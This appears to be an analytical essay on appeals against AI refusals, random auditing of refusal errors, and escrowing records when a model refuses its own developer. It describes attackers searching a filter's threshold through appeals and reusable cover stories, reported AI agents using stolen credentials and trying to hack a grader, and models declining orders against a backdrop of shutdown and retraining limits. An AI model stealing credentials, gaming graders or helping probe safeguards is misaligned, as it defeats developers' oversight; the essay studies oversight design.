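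These figures are also hard to interpret as evidence about bans. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded if the overturned bans roughly correspond to the appeals counted, but some of those bans may date from the previous year. Nobody appealed for 96.5% of the banned accounts. Many of these probably belonged to spammers or people running accounts in bulk, who had no case or could open another account. Others may have belonged to innocent people who gave up.

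### What an attacker learns from an appeal

An attacker learns something about where the reviewer's cutoff lies from every reversal. Suppose an attacker writes 1,023 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to dangerous, and the reviewer would allow every version up to some cutoff. That cutoff could lie in 1,024 places. The attacker appeals the middle version first, then the middle of the remaining range. Each appeal halves the possibilities, so the attacker finds the cutoff after 10 appeals (2^10 = 1,024).

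No real reviewer is that consistent, and one who got ten versions of the same draft from the same account would surely notice. The attacker can also probe the classifier directly, which takes seconds instead of days. But an attacker whose appeal succeeds learns something probing can't reveal, which is the cover story that persuaded a reviewer, and can then reuse or sell it. The success may also suggest that the request fell within the filter's safety margin.

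Cover stories work because a user's purpose is hard to check. In May 2026, according to Leong, Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The user had ties to a military research institute and, after Claude refused, used VPNs (which disguise a user's location) to reach less restricted models. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic still couldn't determine whether the intentions behind the work were benign or malicious.

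If Anthropic couldn't settle this with access to the account's activity, an appeal reviewer is unlikely to settle it from a letter. The reviewer can more easily decide whether it would be acceptable to help everyone who might send the same letter. It probably would be for the cold-virus paper, even if some of the senders are lying, but probably not for the chikungunya project, even if most are honest. This standard makes cover stories much less useful, but an honest chikungunya researcher would lose the appeal and need a verification program instead.

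### What the remedies cost honest users

An operator could require appellants to verify their identity, which would make it harder to spread appeals over many accounts. It would also have hindered one researcher in the September reports, who, according to Tom's Guide, reached Claude from an unsupported region with an automatically generated account. Knowing who someone is can also change how their request looks, as the military affiliation did in the chikungunya case, but it doesn't reveal what a real scientist intends to do.

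Requiring ID for appeals would harm honest users mainly by reducing their privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June that, depending on the method, Anthropic could store a scan of a consumer's ID, a photo or video, and "facial geometry templates". Someone contesting a refusal about an embarrassing infection might have to attach a passport to the question, and many would drop the appeal. The operator could limit the harm by asking for ID only in the most dangerous categories, or only from a user's second appeal onward.

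A limit on appeals slows an attacker's search for the line between allowed and refused requests. If each appeal takes two days, the attacker's 10 appeals take 20 days. With a limit of three a month, they take just over three months. Honest users who share an account are the most likely to hit the limit. A university hospital with 40 research groups, for example, could use up its three appeals in a morning. Counting only rejected appeals would be kinder to these users, but about half of the attacker's appeals would succeed, so the change would roughly double the attacker's allowance.

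Batching decisions adds little protection. If the operator holds all its decisions until the last day of the month, the attacker can no longer use the first answer to choose the second appeal, so three appeals narrow the range to a quarter instead of an eighth. The search then takes five months, since 4⁵ is also 1,024. That delays the attacker by less than two more months, while the laboratory could wait a month for permission to edit its paper. Without a limit on appeals, batching wouldn't help at all, because the attacker could submit every version at once. It would be better to send each decision immediately and hold back only the general lessons, which the operator could publish every quarter.

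The operator can also grant an exception to one user without changing the public rule. The laboratory gets its exception, and attackers who weren't part of the appeal learn nothing. But everyone else with the same problem has to appeal separately, and those with time, good English and experience of writing to institutions will do best. An operator might also find it easier to say yes to a large customer than to a student.

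Unlike an individual appeal, Anthropic's August change to the Fable 5 biology filter helped all users at once, including those who had never complained, and no one had to prove anything. But a change that applies to everyone has to be safe whoever the user is. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept blocking dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, so the laboratory would have gained nothing. An operator probably needs both kinds of relief, with a trigger connecting them. For example, 20 successful appeals under one rule in a quarter could oblige the operator to review that rule.

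### What a random sample adds

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they can't show how common mistakes are. To estimate that, an auditor needs to draw refusals at random, including ones nobody complained about, and ask experts to judge each one.

Suppose the auditor draws 300 refusals and the experts find no errors. If 1% of all refusals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. Even so, an operator with a million refusals could have almost 10,000 wrong ones.

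If the experts find 30 errors in 300 refusals, the estimated error rate is 10%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. To halve the margin, the auditor would have to examine four times as many refusals.

A sample that mixes categories can look more reassuring than it should. If only 15 of the 300 refusals are labeled "bio" and all 15 are correct, the error rate for biology could still be as high as 18%. An auditor who cares about biology should draw 300 biology refusals. The auditor also has to draw the sample before the operator deletes the records, and include refusals that the model wrote itself.

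The experts will make mistakes too. If they mistake 5% of correct refusals for errors, they will report about 15 errors in 300 refusals even if every refusal was correct. Having two experts judge each refusal separately would show how often they disagree. They also need to agree on what counts as an error. The auditor should report separate rates for refusals that broke the operator's own rules and refusals that followed the rules but prevented no plausible harm.

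Appealed cases can't replace the random sample, because users choose which refusals to appeal. Imagine two operators that each refuse 100,000 requests, receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 300 of them:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed appeals | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Wrong refusals in total | 400 | 20,000 |
| True error rate | 0.4% | 20% |

Most wrongly refused users at operator A appealed, while nearly all of those at operator B reworded the request, accepted a fallback answer or left. The two operators have identical appeal figures, although operator B's filter is 50 times worse.

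Appeals do set a minimum for the error rate, but not a maximum. If all 300 reversals were right, at least 0.3% of each operator's refusals were wrong. By the same reasoning, at least about 0.4% of Anthropic's bans were mistakes, if the 42,000 reversals were justified and concerned bans from the same six months.

Random samples also give attackers much less information than appeals do. Attackers can choose what to appeal, but they have no control over which refusals the auditor samples, and they learn nothing about any particular wording from a published error rate of 10%. The auditor can therefore be fairly open about its results, while an appeal reviewer has to be careful about what every reply gives away.

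The auditor should also sample rejected appeals. If 30 of 300 rejected appeals should have succeeded, both the filter and the appeal reviewer are making mistakes, and the people affected have already used their only remedy. The operator should reopen those 30 cases without waiting for the users to ask, and look for the same mistakes in the rejected appeals the auditor didn't sample.

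## What changes when the refused party is the model's own developer?

AI developers use their own models to write code, run tests and draft documents, and a model can refuse its developer just as it can refuse a virology laboratory. When it does, the company that would normally guard the full reason for the refusal is also the party asking for it.

### Why hiding the reason fails

A developer controls the logs, holds the keys and can retrain the model. It can also get past a refusal without knowing the reason for it. An outsider has to search for wording that works, paying for attempts and using up rate limits. The developer can switch off the classifier, rewrite the model's standing instructions or train the model on examples of complying. It may also have a model that was never trained to object. For example, Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for its general-access models, so a specialized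 internal model might fall outside it.

Hiding the reason would also make faults harder to fix, because the developer would struggle to tell a sensible objection from a bug. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter because it could see what the filter was blocking.

An outside copy of the record is still useful as evidence that the model refused, even if somebody later deletes the developer's log or trains the model to comply next time.

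### A mistake, a stolen login and a bad order

Suppose the invented operator also built the model, and decides that the virology laboratory was right. An engineer asks the model to write 500 harmless methods sections about cold viruses, which the company will use to retrain its biology filter. The model wrongly refuses this legitimate instruction because it resembles a request for 500 sets of instructions on growing human viruses. The engineer and the team that trains the model should get the full reason record, including the reasoning and the trigger, within minutes. An outside body could read its copy later in a routine sample.

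Suppose a thief has the engineer's password and tells the model to delete every example of one dangerous virus from the filter's training data. The model refuses and writes in its reasoning that the company's records contain no approval for the change. If the thief sees that, the thief will forge an approval and try again. The account should receive only a short refusal, while a security team outside the engineer's group gets the full record immediately. The outside body should also be able to open its copy immediately, in case the thief is an employee with friends in security. The engineer can see the reason once the security team knows who sent the message.

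An AI agent, as well as a person, could steal an engineer's credentials and use them to give orders to other models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in July to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.

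Suppose a senior executive tells the model to rewrite a safety report so that a failed test looks like a pass, and the model declines. The executive already knows what is wrong with the order, so hiding the reason from them would achieve nothing. The outside body should get the full record immediately and have the right to read it without the company's consent. It should then inform directors who had no part in the order. The public could learn of the refusal after an investigation, or sooner if people are in danger.

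When the model refuses a request from an engineer's account, nobody can be sure whether the request is legitimate, so the software needs one default for disclosing the reason. It could show only the category of the reason at first, then the rest once the engineer confirms the request with a physical security key and a colleague approves it. This would delay an honest engineer by a few minutes and limit a thief who has only a password to the one-word category.

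### Should a model object at all?

eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* reports that Anthropic wants Claude to be able to decline orders from Anthropic itself. Anthropic also writes that its more specific guidelines for Claude should never conflict with the constitution.

The constitution, as published in January 2026, limits how Claude may object. Claude can openly decline an order, but it shouldn't sabotage the work or resist retraining and shutdown. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. For now, it should also basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough.

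Under those rules, the model's objection might reach only the person who gave the order. In the executive's case, that person has the most reason to hide it. Software that automatically sent a copy of every refusal to an outside record would fix this without requiring the model to decide whom to contact.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes the company's September draft, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* had earlier reported that the company's AI head wanted advanced systems to be subordinate and controllable.

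One argument for control, made by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, is that a model's failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning once its developer has given it complicated goals. Any refusal from a model that has learned only to follow instructions suggests that something has broken, but when a model has learned to object on principle, engineers have to work out whether a refusal reflects a principle, a bug or the start of something worse.

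Sealing the reasons from the developer would make mistaken refusals harder to fix. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 internal instructions in a year, of which 980 were legitimate, 19 came from stolen accounts and 1 was misconduct by an executive. Sealing every reason would hide 980 mistakes from the people who could fix them, in order to keep that executive from reading an objection to their own order. The numbers are invented, but misconduct would have to be very common before sealing made sense.

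The case for letting models object is that a perfectly obedient model will help whoever controls it. A dishonest executive today needs accountants and engineers to cooperate, and some of them won't. If AI does their work and never objects, the company loses that check. But the model has to recognize wrongdoing from a handful of documents, and it will sometimes be wrong. For example, an honest executive might request a false report to test whether reviewers would catch it.

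The two companies may disagree more about who should have the final say than about open refusals. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. A model that declines an order and then accepts retraining can still be modified and shut down, although Microsoft could reasonably say it is harder to direct.

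### Copy first, then show

A compromise would let the developer see the reason, but only after an outside body has a copy it can keep:

1. An employee sends an instruction through a gateway, a program that sits between staff and the model and logs every request.
2. The model or a filter refuses, and the gateway writes the full reason record.
3. The gateway encrypts the record and sends it to the outside body.
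4. The outside body returns a signed and dated receipt.
5. The gateway shows the refusal to the employee and releases the record to the developer.

The exchange would normally take less than a second. The order matters because a company that reads the record first can decide what to send. The outside body needs the record, not just a commitment, though a shared key could keep most copies sealed until an audit or a complaint.

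If the outside body's server fails, the gateway should still release the reasons and send the copies later, so that an outage doesn't stop engineers from fixing faults. A company could fake an outage, but the outside body would notice if one coincided with a disputed order.

This arrangement works well for the engineer who wanted 500 methods sections, because the engineer gets everything needed to fix the refusal. The main drawback is that some confidential training work leaves the company in encrypted form. The arrangement is also effective against the thief, who can't erase the copy held outside the company.

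The executive's case is harder. The outside copy preserves the first refusal, but the executive could then have someone run the model outside the gateway or retrain it to comply, and no later refusals would be copied.

The outside body could check for such retraining by giving old refused instructions to each new version of the model. If the model refused to falsify the safety report in 19 of 20 runs in March but in only 1 of 20 in April, the change would be far too large to be chance. However, a legitimate fix to the virology refusals would produce the same drop in refusals of the engineer's request. The outside body would therefore have to ask what each round of retraining was for, since a fix meant for virology shouldn't make a model willing to falsify safety reports.

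A refusal record may also implicate an innocent employee. The outside body should treat the model's reasoning as a lead to investigate, and give the employee a gist of the accusation before acting on it.

### Who could hold the copy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators need, among other things, expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. The closest existing candidate is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

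The ban on customer data would prevent METR from seeing the refusal the virology laboratory received, but an instruction from Anthropic's own staff isn't customer data. The exception for privileged information could matter more. If the company's lawyers investigated the executive's order, METR might not see their findings, though it could probably still see the original refusal.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how much evidence a company with redaction rights can remove. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

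The same work also shows why an outsider should see the originals. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version understated how much AI development was accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. (McCandlish described this study as separate from the new evaluator program.)

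An outside body could announce that a model had refused an order from its developer and that the developer had redacted the order. Readers would at least know to ask questions, even if they couldn't judge the answers.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

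OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people for four months, with access to monitoring systems and the behavior those systems have flagged. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developer during internal use. Refusal records could help because they would show when a model openly declined work instead of quietly doing it badly.

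Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Thezvi welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Four months is also too short for a body that would have to compare a model's refusals from year to year.

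Money can compromise an evaluator too. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such evaluators exist yet.

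The outside body would also have to protect the records from theft. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models in March. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive. Such attacks are another reason for the outside body to hold only encrypted copies and part of the decryption key.

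### The OpenAI dismissals

An outside body would need employees to explain what a refused instruction meant. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how risky such conversations can feel.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

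OpenAI disputed this. According to the Associated Press, the company told reporters that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI didn't publish the details. Thezvi was skeptical of the company but accepted that it could have legal and practical reasons not to.

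Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI's public phrase, "breach of trust", gives them about as little information as the label "bio".

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed the November agreement with METR five weeks later. It is harder to know whether employees now speak less freely to evaluators.

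With automatic copying, no employee would have to risk their job to send a refusal record outside the company. But the outside body would still need someone to tell it whether the executive's false report was fraud or a test. The record would also be less useful if the company could no longer read its models' reasoning, as Korbak feared.

### What the law gives an outside body

No state law on advanced AI appears to require developers to keep records of refused internal instructions or to send those records to anyone.

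| Measure | Start | What outsiders get | Does it reach refusal records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protected reports from some employees | Only if a record forms part of a serious incident or an employee's report |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Probably only as part of a serious incident |
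| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | Only if the audit covers them |
| Amodei's proposal | Not law | Evaluators with employee-like access | Probably, if evaluators can read internal logs |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the reporting deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits.

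California's incident rules cover events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that openly declines an order isn't deceiving its developer, so the developer wouldn't have to notify the state. If the model had secretly sabotaged the executive's report instead, the developer might have had to do so in an extreme case.

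The whistleblower rules in SB 53 are more useful. They protect employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety employee who found a record of the model refusing to falsify the report could have good grounds to take it to the attorney general. METR isn't a protected recipient, so an employee who took the record there would need the company's permission or protection under another law.

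The Illinois audits could cover refusals if a developer's safety framework included them. But if auditors check only the commitments in the framework, a developer could avoid an audit of its refusal records by leaving them out. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and worries that companies will write one document for the law and follow another.

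The most promising route is embedded evaluators, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes one of five principles for a future law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September, he had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. He said they would check safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how companies train their models. An evaluator with that access could probably read the refusal logs and ask why the company retrained a model soon after an awkward refusal.

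But evaluators who can read a company's logs still don't have a copy that the company can't alter. Companies would also have a motive not to create one. Thezvi quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. If the executive's false report led to an injury, a record that the company's own model had objected would be powerful evidence in court. A law that gave evaluators access to the logs would therefore also have to require an outside copy.
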